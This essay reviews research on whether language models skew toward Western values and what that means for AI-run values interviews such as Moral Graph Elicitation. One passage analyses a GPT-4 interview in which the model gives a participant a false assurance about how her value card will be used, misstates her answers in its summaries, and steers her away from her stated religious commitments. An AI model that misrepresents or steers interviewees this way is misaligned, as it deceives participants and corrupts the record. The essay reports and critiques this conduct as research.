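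None of these studies establishes what causes the leaning. Tao and colleagues suggest the English prompts, the training text or the values of American developers as possible causes. Qi and colleagues found that a country's internet freedom explained less than half of the effect of being Western or rich, perhaps because people in countries with freer internet publish more of what they think. But internet freedom is only a rough proxy for what is in the training data, which companies don't disclose.

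### Knowing what other people think is wrong

A model's own answers could lean Western even if it can accurately describe what Egyptians think about divorce. That ability would presumably help an interviewer, so the evidence about it is worth keeping separate.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested about 20 models against two surveys, using 19 moral topics in 55 countries from the WVS and eight topics in 39 countries from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey. For most models, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to opposite statements, such as that people in a named country believe divorce is ethical or unethical. OpenAI's chat models gave numerical ratings instead. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the WVS and 0.62 with Pew, while Llama-2 70B's correlations were −0.33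 and −0.60.

These correlations pool every country and topic, so a model could get a positive score just by reproducing the worldwide tendency to condemn theft more than divorce, without capturing any differences between cultures. GPT-4o's 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that it can predict Egyptians' values, and no evidence about whether its own values are Western.

The same team's companion study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to claiming a Western skew. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), people's average score across the WVS topics was −0.58, while the models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. The models' scores varied less between countries, with a variance of at most 0.02 compared with 0.08 in the survey. The researchers interpret these results as a liberal, homogenised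 view of morality.

There are good reasons to doubt that the models' answers were liberal. The study used only small, old models such as GPT-2, and they did no better than chance at judging whether two countries' moral views were similar or different. The 19 topics also include stealing, taking bribes and wife-beating, which few liberals would defend, so a high average looks more like confusion than liberalism. The researchers also recoded "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If those zeros entered the averages, they made the survey respondents look stricter than they were.

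Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three newer models, one each from the United States, Poland and China. They asked each model to answer WVS questions as people from all three countries, described by sex, age and education. None of the models did best on its own country, so choosing a local model doesn't guarantee that it will represent local people well. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was farthest from its own population, with a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.44, the worst result in the study. It was also by far the smallest of the three, so the result may reflect its size as much as its training.

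### Is a WEIRD answer a fault?

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether less WEIRD answers are more likely to violate human rights. They had three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters, and counted a violation if at least two judges found one. People also checked a sample of 150 answers, and the judges were right 91% of the time. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers counted as violations, with the models ordered from most to least Western by tau score.

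| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Western countries (tau) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| ASEAN declaration (Southeast Asia) | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Arab Charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| African Charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

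The researchers conclude that models less aligned with WEIRD values were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Their table supports this only when the other models are compared with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was more Western than GPT-4, yet it did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and was the worst of the five under the ASEAN declaration. With only five models, and judges who were wrong 9% of the time, differences of this size can't show that making a model less Western makes it more likely to violate human rights. GPT-4 may have had better safety training.

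Some of the violations are also questionable. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections. The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, but reporting a violation is different from approving of it. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, produced several clearer violations. For example, it agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility.

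On some individual questions, it is still easy to see why someone would prefer the WEIRD answer. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan. Few people would want to move the model toward the Tajik average. "Never" is also not a purely Western answer, since almost a quarter of Tajik respondents gave it and the regional charters share the Universal Declaration's commitment to equality and dignity.

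But many WEIRD answers are unrelated to rights. GPT-3.5 answered "not at all" when asked how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives. In Singapore 77% of respondents gave a similar answer, compared with 23% in Kenya. This answer is a claim about what happens in a neighbourhood, and a model that assumes it's true when interviewing a Kenyan may misclassify a reasonable fear of the police as a general distrust of authority.

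Whether a WEIRD answer is a fault also depends on the model's job. If a man asks for advice, a model should tell him that beating his wife is never justified, whatever his neighbours think. But if the model is recording his values and he thinks it is sometimes justified, that answer would misreport him. MGE doesn't need the interviewer to improve anyone's values, because other participants later judge which values are wiser. If the model removes the bad values first, the moral graph will show a consensus that people never reached, and nobody will know how many disagreed.

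Designers could reasonably exclude some values from an alignment target. They could do this openly by applying a published rule after the interviews, so that participants can see what was excluded and object.

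## Does the Western pattern hold across wordings, languages and newer models?

Almost all the evidence that models are WEIRD comes from questions in English, as Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) point out in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*. Much of it also comes from models that their developers have since replaced. A model that answers like a Finn in English might answer more like an Egyptian in Arabic. Its answers might also change if the options came in a different order, or if it could decline to choose.

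### Asking in the local language

Vicario and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation, 13 questions that the WVS shares with the European Values Study. Each question asks whether an action such as divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the original questionnaire wording in every language in which people had taken the survey, asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. To get one score per country, they weighted each language's average by the share of respondents who had used that language. Nigeria's weights were 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

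The model's answers varied by language, but this variation didn't reproduce the differences between populations. The answers matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries and less well elsewhere. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while countries within each group tended to be slightly further apart.

The weighting causes some of this compression. Kenya's score is 86% the model's English answers and 14% its Swahili answers, while Britain's is entirely English, so only 14% of any difference between the Swahili and English answers can appear between the two countries. Egypt, Lebanon, Libya and four other Arabic-speaking countries all get the same score. But the weighting can't explain the result for countries with a language of their own, such as Bangladesh or Thailand.

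The results also depend heavily on the subject.

| Questions | People in the surveys | gpt-4o-mini | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civic norms:** benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Disapprove, including in several non-WEIRD countries | Condemns these almost without exception, more strictly than people do | Almost disappear |
| **Personal and bioethical morality:** homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | More accepting in WEIRD countries | Stays near the range of WEIRD countries in every language | Shrink, mainly between WEIRD and other countries |
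| **Public order:** suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Vary widely within both groups | Differs from WEIRD populations in both directions; seems more accepting than people elsewhere | No strong pattern |
| **Political violence:** one question | Reject it almost everywhere | More accepting, often near the middle of the scale | Grow |

Only the model's answers to the personal and bioethical questions fit the definition of a Western skew well. Its answers on bribery are stricter than almost everyone's, including Westerners', and its answers on political violence exaggerate the differences between countries. But its answers on abortion, one of the three topics in MGE's trial, do look Western.

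The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the change on these questions. Its results section reports mostly negative deviations outside WEIRD countries and concludes that the model was more restrictive than people there. But the appendix defines a deviation as the survey score minus the model's score, so a negative number means the model was more accepting. The results section interprets negative numbers this way for prostitution and the death penalty. The discussion also says that the model's answers fell in the WEIRD range and that people in WEIRD countries are more accepting. If both statements are true, the model must have been more accepting than people in stricter countries, so "more restrictive" is probably a slip. Readers can check the direction in an interactive version of the scatterplots, which gives each country's position.

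Vicario and colleagues also formed the four groups by putting together questions with similar patterns of error across countries, so some contrast between the groups was bound to appear. With 13 questions, that contrast may not extend to other moral topics.

When models make countries' values look more alike, they don't always make them look more Western. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of different countries on six cultural dimensions. The portrayals were all very similar and close to the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension.

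The language of a prompt can affect a model's answers more than who built the model does. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 WVS questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. So if GPT-4 and a Chinese model agree when both interview in English, the shared language may be the reason.

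### Do models carry English morals into other languages?

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) concludes that language models don't skew values toward Western framings, at least not uniformly. Aksoy used a 36-item questionnaire that measures how much weight someone gives to care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. He ran it 100 times in each of eight languages on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo, then compared the answers with people's in six of the languages.

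Both the language and the model affected the scores. Aksoy takes this variation as evidence that models adapt to each language. But in follow-up tests, English didn't differ significantly from the other languages in most comparisons, apart from some larger differences with Spanish. Those results are equally consistent with models giving much the same moral responses in every language. Even a large difference between languages wouldn't show that a model's responses had moved toward the values of the people who speak them.

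The models' scores were most stable and closest to people's in English, and further from people's in Arabic and Japanese. This agrees with Vicario and colleagues' finding that models match Western populations best. But the models didn't always give Western answers. All four put more weight on loyalty in the languages that Aksoy classified as WEIRD than in the others, though that classification is questionable because it counts Russian as WEIRD.

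### Language or country?

A chatbot's advice might depend on the language a person writes in or on where they say they are from. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested these effects separately in three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It asked them for advice on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a career abroad when ageing parents need support, and a family that opposes therapy. It varied whether the dilemma was in English or the local language, and whether it included a sentence such as "I am from India".

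Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The American baseline, in English with no country named, was 4.23. The table gives the averages across the three models for some of the other countries.

| | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
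| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Average of all nine countries | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

Except in Hindi, writing in the local language changed the advice only slightly from the American baseline. Prompts in Spanish and German got almost equally individualist advice when they didn't name a country. When English prompts named the country, the advice scored 3.50 for Mexico and 4.40 for Germany. So the models did associate different advice with the two countries, but using Spanish or German alone did little to bring out the difference.

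Once the prompt named the country, switching between English and the local language made little difference on average. Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and the difference for GPT-5.4 wasn't statistically significant. The Claude and Gemini differences may not remain significant after correcting for testing three models.

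The scoring models were given each person's country, which could have influenced their scores. Nigeria provides a rough check because its prompts with no country named had the same wording as the American ones. The Nigerian replies scored 4.17 and the American replies 4.23, so the country information seems to have had little effect.

The audit's main claim is that advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the largest gap, 1.85 points, in Nigeria. That claim is much less secure because the scores representing local values look wrong. The audit uses WVS question 45 for attitudes to divorce, but Vicario and colleagues list divorce as question 185. Several countries also score exactly 1.00 or 5.00. Jeripity Venkata explains these scores as the ends of the survey's response scale, but a national average can only reach the end of a scale if every respondent gave that answer.

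These scores partly determine the result. For four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's local score is 5.00, so no advice could have been more individualist. Nigeria's is between 1.00 and 1.09 for the same four, so almost any advice would have seemed too individualist. The scoring may have produced Japan's negative gap, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to models relying on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese.

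The dilemmas may also favour individualist replies. The people in them often say what they want, for example that they don't want to give up a career or that they "genuinely need help". A good adviser in Lagos might tell someone with a year of severe anxiety to see a therapist too. Without advice from people in each country for comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the individualism is Western and how much comes from taking the person's wishes seriously.

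### Are the answers stable enough to mean anything?

All this evidence depends on the assumption that a model's answers reflect something about the model and not just the format of the test. That format can be artificial. Aksoy, for example, instructed the models not to explain their reasoning and to avoid words including "cannot", "however" and "unfortunately".

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested what models do when they aren't forced to choose an answer. They used the Political Compass Test, which uses people's agreement with 62 statements to place them on a left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. When the prompt listed the options but didn't insist on a choice, four of the ten models never chose one, and even the most compliant model didn't choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 of these replies, 95%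 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. Both versions of GPT-4 hardly ever chose an option, even when they were told that the user's grandmother would die otherwise.

Small changes in wording also changed GPT-3.5's answers. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases of the prompt, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position changed by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the same test.

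Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write freely, for example in a blog post, but still take a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in writing. No statement changed the other way. The written answers were generally more libertarian and more right-wing, but a tendency to disagree could have caused this, because the effect of disagreeing depends on which way a statement leans.

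Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise the same problem for culture. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions with survey data from 15 countries. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an answer's number instead of its full text, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. That difference was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of a step on a four-point question.

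Forced choice can create a preference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. When it had four options and none was neutral, it favoured some nationalities over others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time.

Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from each country would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. They conclude that the models don't resemble any of these populations.

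This may be too harsh, because the comparison is between single answers and country averages. Suppose 60% of one country chooses option 2 and 40% chooses option 3, and another country has the reverse split. Their averages are 2.4 and 2.6, which are 0.2 apart. A model that picks option 2 is 0.4 from the first country's average, twice that gap, but so is every citizen who picked option 2. A fairer test would compare the model with individual respondents, or compare its full distribution of answers with the country's.

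*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation of why models make poor stand-ins for survey respondents. According to the preprint, a model's answers to any one question represent only a small part of society, but which part changes at random from question to question. On this view, a model may answer like a Swedish student on divorce and like a Polish pensioner on taxes. The researchers call this machine bias, to distinguish it from a social bias that consistently favours one group.

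### Does a Western lean survive the criticism?

Machine bias and a Western lean can coexist. Suppose a model's answer to every question is shifted 0.5 points toward the WEIRD answer and also has a random error of about 3 points. The random error would hide the shift on any single question, but averaged over the 262 variables that Atari and colleagues used, it would shrink to about 0.2 points and the shift would be visible. Entirely random errors would not easily explain why studies with different models and methods keep finding that the countries whose answers best match the models' are mostly rich or Western.

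Averaging only removes errors that differ from question to question. If a model tends to pick the first option, and "agree" always comes first, averaging over more questions won't remove the bias. Researchers would have to reverse the options half the time. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten descriptions of the imagined respondent, which protects against the effect of how the respondent is described but not the effect of option order.

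Some evidence also suggests that the direction of a lean is more stable than its size. GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the political compass under all ten paraphrases, although their exact positions changed a lot. To justify using the same test, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado (2024), which found that models' political biases kept their direction across different questionnaires. However, that agreement is weaker evidence if all the questionnaires force a choice, and political leanings are a limited guide to cultural ones.

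Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make cultural tests "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to break the results. Researchers could also test models less directly. In *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected a Llama model's word associations for 12,000 cues and compared them with those of about 90,000 English speakers. This avoids asking the model for an opinion, but the study included only Western speakers, so it can't yet show whether the model's associations are Western.

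Given this criticism, the Western pattern still holds in averages over many questions but is a poor guide to any one topic. That matters for MGE, whose trial asked about only three situations. A model with a modest Western lean overall could still distort views on parenting in a direction unrelated to that lean.

### From a model's answers to its conduct as an interviewer

Even if the survey results were completely stable, they would describe only a model's own answers, not how it records other people's. A model might give Western answers itself but still record a participant's answers faithfully, just as a court interpreter with strong opinions about divorce can translate a witness accurately.

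When a model answers a survey question, its answer has to come from its training or from the prompt's description of a respondent. In an interview, it also has the participant's words. If a woman has said that she can't divorce because she made a vow before God, the model doesn't need to guess her view, and its own default may have little influence on the card. That default probably matters more when she is vague and the model has to fill in the rest.

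A model that shows no Western lean in surveys could still skew the values it elicits from people. It might, for example, follow up on remarks about personal feelings and pass over remarks about duties to parents. Multiple-choice surveys wouldn't reveal this habit, because they contain no remarks for the model to follow up on.

The context in which a model is used can also change its judgements. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models in five contexts. Their choices changed most on subjective matters, such as trade-offs between harms and fairness between groups. These changes followed a pattern, and the choices in a neutral context weren't simply an average of those in the others. A model's answers to a survey prompt with no context may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves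 with an interviewer's instructions.

Jeripity Venkata's audit is closer to ordinary use than a survey is, but giving advice is still different from recording values. The three models gave less individualist advice to someone who said they were from Mexico, and the same adjustment could cause problems in interviews. A model writing a card could make an unusually individualist Mexican woman sound more devoted to family than she is. That error would move her card away from Western framings, even though the model leans toward them by default.

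Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people will use them and limiting claims to those situations. By that standard, the survey evidence is a reason to suspect a Western skew in elicitation, but it doesn't measure one. Evidence from writing tasks comes closer, because the model works from a person's own words. The link between survey answers and elicitation would be much stronger if several models handled the same interviews and those with the most Western survey answers also wrote the most Western cards.

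## Can a model's interview questions steer what people say they value?

An interviewer can influence what someone's values card says before anyone writes it, because each question affects what the person talks about next. For example, in the one complete interview in the MGE paper, a Christian woman wanted to talk about God's law, but GPT-4 kept asking about her life.

She was not a typical participant, because her opening message scored as the most ideological of the answers to the abortion question. Klingefjord and colleagues used a prompt to score opening messages from 1 to 5, based on slogans, strong judgements about other people's lives and attempts to persuade. The researchers present her interview as evidence that the method works even for someone like her.

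### The interview, turn by turn

The participant began by saying that the girl in the scenario should do what Jesus would want and not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God. GPT-4 asked the participant for a personal story about a decision she had based on these values.

She instead argued that God forbids killing, that people in ancient times had ways to abort babies, and that God never said babies were exempt. GPT-4 could have asked how she works out what a commandment covers, which would have fit its instructions for people who offer a rule. But it asked for another story, about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her.

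This time she told a story, but faith hadn't guided her in it. In college, when she was already a Christian, she once thought she was pregnant, and she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. GPT-4 asked what stood out when she looked back. She said she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. GPT-4 then asked which feelings, thoughts or moments were especially meaningful. She said she thinks of how others would feel, recalled being scared and worried, and admitted that she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions.

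The conversation was now about a frightened student, and the participant herself brought it back to God. When GPT-4 asked whether attending to these things opened up new possibilities, she said that it would if she remembered to look to the Bible, and that the Bible tells Christians what to do in almost any circumstance. GPT-4 then asked whether consulting it made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both, in nearly the same words. GPT-4 didn't ask what the Bible says or how she interprets it.

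GPT-4 then showed her the Religious Adherence card, an instruction for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs, with a question about what she would change. She answered "Yes exactly", as long as the user is a Christian. She explained that, according to her Bible, other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion would violate her own faith.

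A small edit, such as "ChatGPT should help Christians follow the Bible", would have met this objection. GPT-4 instead kept the card's wording and changed its explanation of what the card was for. It told her that the card concerned her personal values and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. It added that ChatGPT would respect other users' beliefs too, which was what she had objected to. She said no, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false god. GPT-4 then narrowed the question to ChatGPT's conversations with her. She replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value.

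GPT-4's assurance was also wrong. The participant had agreed to the value only for her own conversations, but Klingefjord and colleagues put it in the shared moral graph.

### Did the questions change the card?

The personal questions changed the conversation but had little effect on the card. It omits the pregnancy scare, the fear, the concern for others and the change of mind. One line refers to actions that align with the user's religious beliefs. GPT-4 had used almost the same phrase in its first reply, when it said she believed in "aligning actions according to religious teachings". Another line, about beliefs guiding decisions, resembles GPT-4's second question. The line about consequences may come from her remark about outcomes, but she was talking about an abortion, and the line is about not adhering to religious beliefs.

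GPT-4 could probably have written most of this card after her first message. The questions may have mattered mainly because she spent several turns on her past that she could have spent explaining how God's commands apply. We can't know whether a better question would have led to a better card, since nobody interviewed her twice.

The interview therefore shows how a model could steer someone's stated values, by moving the conversation from a universal law to personal experience and then paraphrasing the law as a personal belief. But an interview with one American can't show a cross-cultural effect, because any more liberal view of religion that GPT-4 pulled her toward is also common in the US.

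To find a cross-cultural effect, researchers would need to recruit participants from several countries who open with similar commands, and measure how often the model turns those commands into personal stories. They would also need Americans who open with secular slogans. If GPT-4 also asked someone who wrote "her body, her choice" for a personal story, and misread the answer just as often, it would be treating both participants alike. That treatment could still distort the Christian's answer more, because a story about one's own choice suits a belief in personal choice better than it suits a commandment.

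### Choosing what to ask next

Most answers contain several things an interviewer could ask about. Which one the interviewer picks depends on its instructions as well as on the underlying model. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers on 450 people, on the topics of weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. All five ran on GPT-5.4 mini, but they behaved differently. One, InterviewGPT, tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a sufficient answer, and a participant complained of hearing the same question for the sixth time. Another, LLMRoleplay, asked for concrete examples and then moved on, and it drew out the most relevant material.

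If a single model can conduct such different interviews, we can't attribute a bias in MGE's interviews to GPT-4 without also testing GPT-4 with other instructions.

Ivey and colleagues also counted leading questions, which they define as remarks that suggest a desired answer, embed an assumption or steer the participant. GPT-4's question about whether the Bible made the participant feel more confident would probably count. They don't treat every leading question as a fault, because some interviewing styles use them deliberately. Their study had no human interviewers and didn't compare cultures. It shows that researchers can count leading questions fairly reliably, but not how much those questions change people's answers.

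A person could screen the questions before participants see them. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 17 people with experience of qualitative research lead practice interviews, while a co-interviewer chose which of GPT-4o's follow-up questions to ask and could edit them. MGE's participants had no co-interviewer to catch a bad question. Some of the 17 interviewers worried that a model would say something discriminatory or culturally inappropriate that they couldn't smooth over. A minority thought it might make fewer mistakes than a human, especially if someone could intervene. Both views are opinions about what might happen, and a researcher played the interviewee in the practice interviews.

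### Restating the answer

GPT-4 usually summarised the participant's last answer before asking its next question. The table compares four of her answers with its summaries.

| What she said | How GPT-4 summarised it |
|---|---|
| God never exempted babies from his law | She had shared her "personal perspective as a Christian" |
| She would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself | She had been torn between her situation and her faith |
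| She had been scared and hadn't fully considered the outcome | She attends to her fear and reflects on the full outcome when making decisions |
| Attending to these things helps if she remembers to look to the Bible | She also consults religious texts |

The first and last summaries best fit the suspicion of a Western skew. The first presents a law for everybody as a perspective, and the last presents the Bible as one source of guidance among several. The other two contain more ordinary mistakes. The second describes her as torn, though she hadn't said so, and the third reverses her meaning by presenting something she failed to do as a habit.

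A mistaken summary can skew a model's later questions because it stays in the conversation the model uses to write them. In the next turn, GPT-4 repeated its mistaken claim about outcomes. The participant never corrected it, perhaps because she was busy answering the question that came with it.

Some designers build these summaries into the interviewer. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling*, instruct a small Llama model to begin each turn with a reply of under ten words that agrees with the participant's answer or reflects on it. The 41 people who tried the system rated it highly for satisfaction and engagement, but people may enjoy an interviewer that seems to listen whether or not it understands them.

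### Asking for a personal story

The request for a story is meant to help MGE get past slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people find it harder to fake a value they haven't lived by, because they learn what to pay attention to only by practicing it.

That argument works better for curiosity or honesty than for a commandment. People can believe a rule binds them even when they break it. The participant's story was about a time when she would have broken the commandment, so asking what she paid attention to then reveals how she went wrong rather than what she values. The story may also have put her among the 60 participants the researchers counted as having relevant experience of abortion.

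In Ivey and colleagues' interviews, participants who were reluctant to share things about themselves were especially uncomfortable discussing sensitive topics such as discrimination in detail. They often reported a question or left a note in the survey afterwards instead of telling the interviewer. But participants simulated by a language model tended to object openly, which prompted the interviewer to move on.

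This matters for using MGE in other cultures. Norms of respect, disclosure and trust differ between cultures, as Zhang and colleagues note when they call for cross-cultural tests. Where people consider it rude to refuse a question, participants may politely offer a harmless story, and the model could not distinguish it from a sincere one. Researchers who test interviewers only on simulated participants would probably miss this problem.

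### The language of the interview

The published interview is in English, so researchers using MGE in northern Nigeria would have to either interview people in English, which many speak as a second language, or translate the process into Hausa. The central question, "What do you pay attention to?", might mean something slightly different in translation. The model could also behave differently in Hausa, since Han and Liu found that models' survey answers clustered more by language than by model.

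Letting people speak their answers would help those who find typing difficult, but transcription adds another source of error. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on AI interviewers that speak. The best English speech-to-text systems get about 5% of words wrong, but the average for live transcription is about 10.9%. Heavy accents may raise the error rate, and error rates in other languages need more research, according to the review. Researchers can correct the transcript later from a recording, but the model will already have based its next question on the faulty version.

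### Do models interview some cultures as outsiders?

In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) looked for cultural differences in the interviews that models write. They told five models to act as a journalist reporting on the culture of one of ten countries and to write an interview with a local person, inventing both the questions and the answers. The 400 prompts for each country varied the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether the interviewer's language suggested someone from outside the interviewee's culture.

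The table shows the percentage of scripts with an outsider's perspective. The last column also includes Russia, Zambia, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, Pakistan and Cuba.

| Model | United States | India | China | Papua New Guinea | Average of the nine countries other than the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 51% | 42% | 73% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 39% | 49% | 94% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 21% | 46% | 85% | 57% |
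| Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 19% | 45% | 87% | 53% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21% | 48% | 52% | 79% | 60% |

Qwen and DeepSeek, both built by Chinese companies, wrote as outsiders in about half of their scripts set in China, but much less often in scripts set in the United States.

The prompts may have caused part of the gap. They were in English, and one asked for a "news correspondent" reporting on a country's cultures. A correspondent who writes in English from Papua New Guinea could easily be a foreigner. The judge's decisions were also only moderately reliable. Their agreement score with two human annotators was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.60. And because the United States was the only WEIRD country in the study, the results don't show whether the models would treat Swedes as insiders too.

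An outsider who asks what a festival means may learn more than an insider who assumes they know. The models' choice of subjects is more worrying. Words such as "individualism" and "inclusion" were distinctive of the American scripts, while "piety", "dragon" and "lantern" were distinctive of the Chinese ones.

If a model expects a Chinese participant to care about filial piety, it may ask about it, get a polite answer and record filial piety as one of the participant's values. That would move the record away from WEIRD values, as would making an individualist Mexican woman sound devoted to her family.

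Wan and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. In a preliminary test, giving GPT-4o Wikipedia or Reddit passages about each culture didn't help. Telling models to avoid assumptions and stereotypes did help, and having them criticise and rewrite their own scripts generally worked better. In the most elaborate version, GPT-4o reviewed each script up to three times, which cut the gap between the United States and the average of the other countries from 56 percentage points to 13 on a subset of 500 prompts.

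The gap shrank mainly because GPT-4o began to treat Americans as foreigners too, not because it learned to write like a local. Its share of outsider scripts rose from 43% to 94% for China, and from 0% to 80% for the United States. Wan and colleagues accept this, since they define fairness as taking the same stance toward every culture. An outsider's stance may even suit an interview about values, because an interviewer that takes nothing for granted would have to ask the Christian participant what she meant by God's law. But the scripts can't test whether the model would understand her answer, because the answers in them are invented.

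### Human interviewers steer people too

A human interviewer might also have misread the Christian participant, or made her less willing to mention the pregnancy scare. The *MimiTalk* study found that people were more open with an AI about sensitive subjects, and Tirumala and colleagues report that years of research on automated surveys suggest the same. But they also cite work suggesting that changing an AI interviewer's voice may affect answers much as changing the human interviewer does. If so, participants in Lagos might answer the same questions differently depending on whether the voice sounded American or Nigerian.

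The review finds the evidence on the quality of models' follow-up questions inconclusive. It compares AI interviewers mainly with older automated phone systems, not with people, and three of its four authors work for a research company. Guven and colleagues did compare an AI interviewer with human ones. The AI asked more questions, which gave it more chances to learn about people but also to steer them. Their sample of students was too small to show how differences between AI and human interviewers vary across cultures.

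Using one model for every interview can also bias the average more than using many human interviewers. Suppose each human interviewer shifts people's answers in a random direction, typically by half a point on a ten-point scale. If 25 interviewers share the work equally, their shifts partly cancel, and the average is typically off by 0.5/√25, or 0.1 points. A single model that shifts answers by half a point would leave the average off by that much no matter how many people it interviewed. As with survey questions, though, averaging reduces only the errors that interviewers don't share. Twenty-five graduates of the same American university might steer Nigerian participants in the same direction as GPT-4.

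This problem matters more as the projects grow. Ivey and colleagues cite Anthropic's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (March 2026) as an example of large-scale AI interviewing. With that many people, if answers on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 2.5, the random error in the average would be less than 0.01 points. A consistent shift of even 0.1 points caused by the interviewer would be more than ten times that, and could easily be mistaken for a precise finding about what people value.

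## What changes when a model writes a person's value down?

After an MGE interview, GPT-4 condenses the conversation into a short values card that leaves out most of what the participant said. The model has to decide what the value is about, how broadly to describe it and which of the participant's reasons to keep.

A woman might give an interviewer three reasons for looking after her mother at home: her mother raised her, so she owes her this; God tells people to honour their parents; and the neighbours would think less of her brothers if she sent her mother away. A model could write either of these cards from her answer.

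| | Card 1 | Card 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Honouring a Parent | Compassionate Presence |
| Summary | Give parents the care that their children owe them | Support people in caring for those they love |
| Policies | What my mother did for me; what God commands; how my choice affects my family's standing | Moments of closeness; feelings of tenderness; opportunities to care without losing myself |

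Card 2 adds love for her mother, which she probably feels but never mentioned, and omits all three of the reasons she gave. It presents her duty as a feeling she may have and an option she may take. If a model did this mainly to people who talk about duty, its cards would skew Western, even though each one sounded kind and reasonable.

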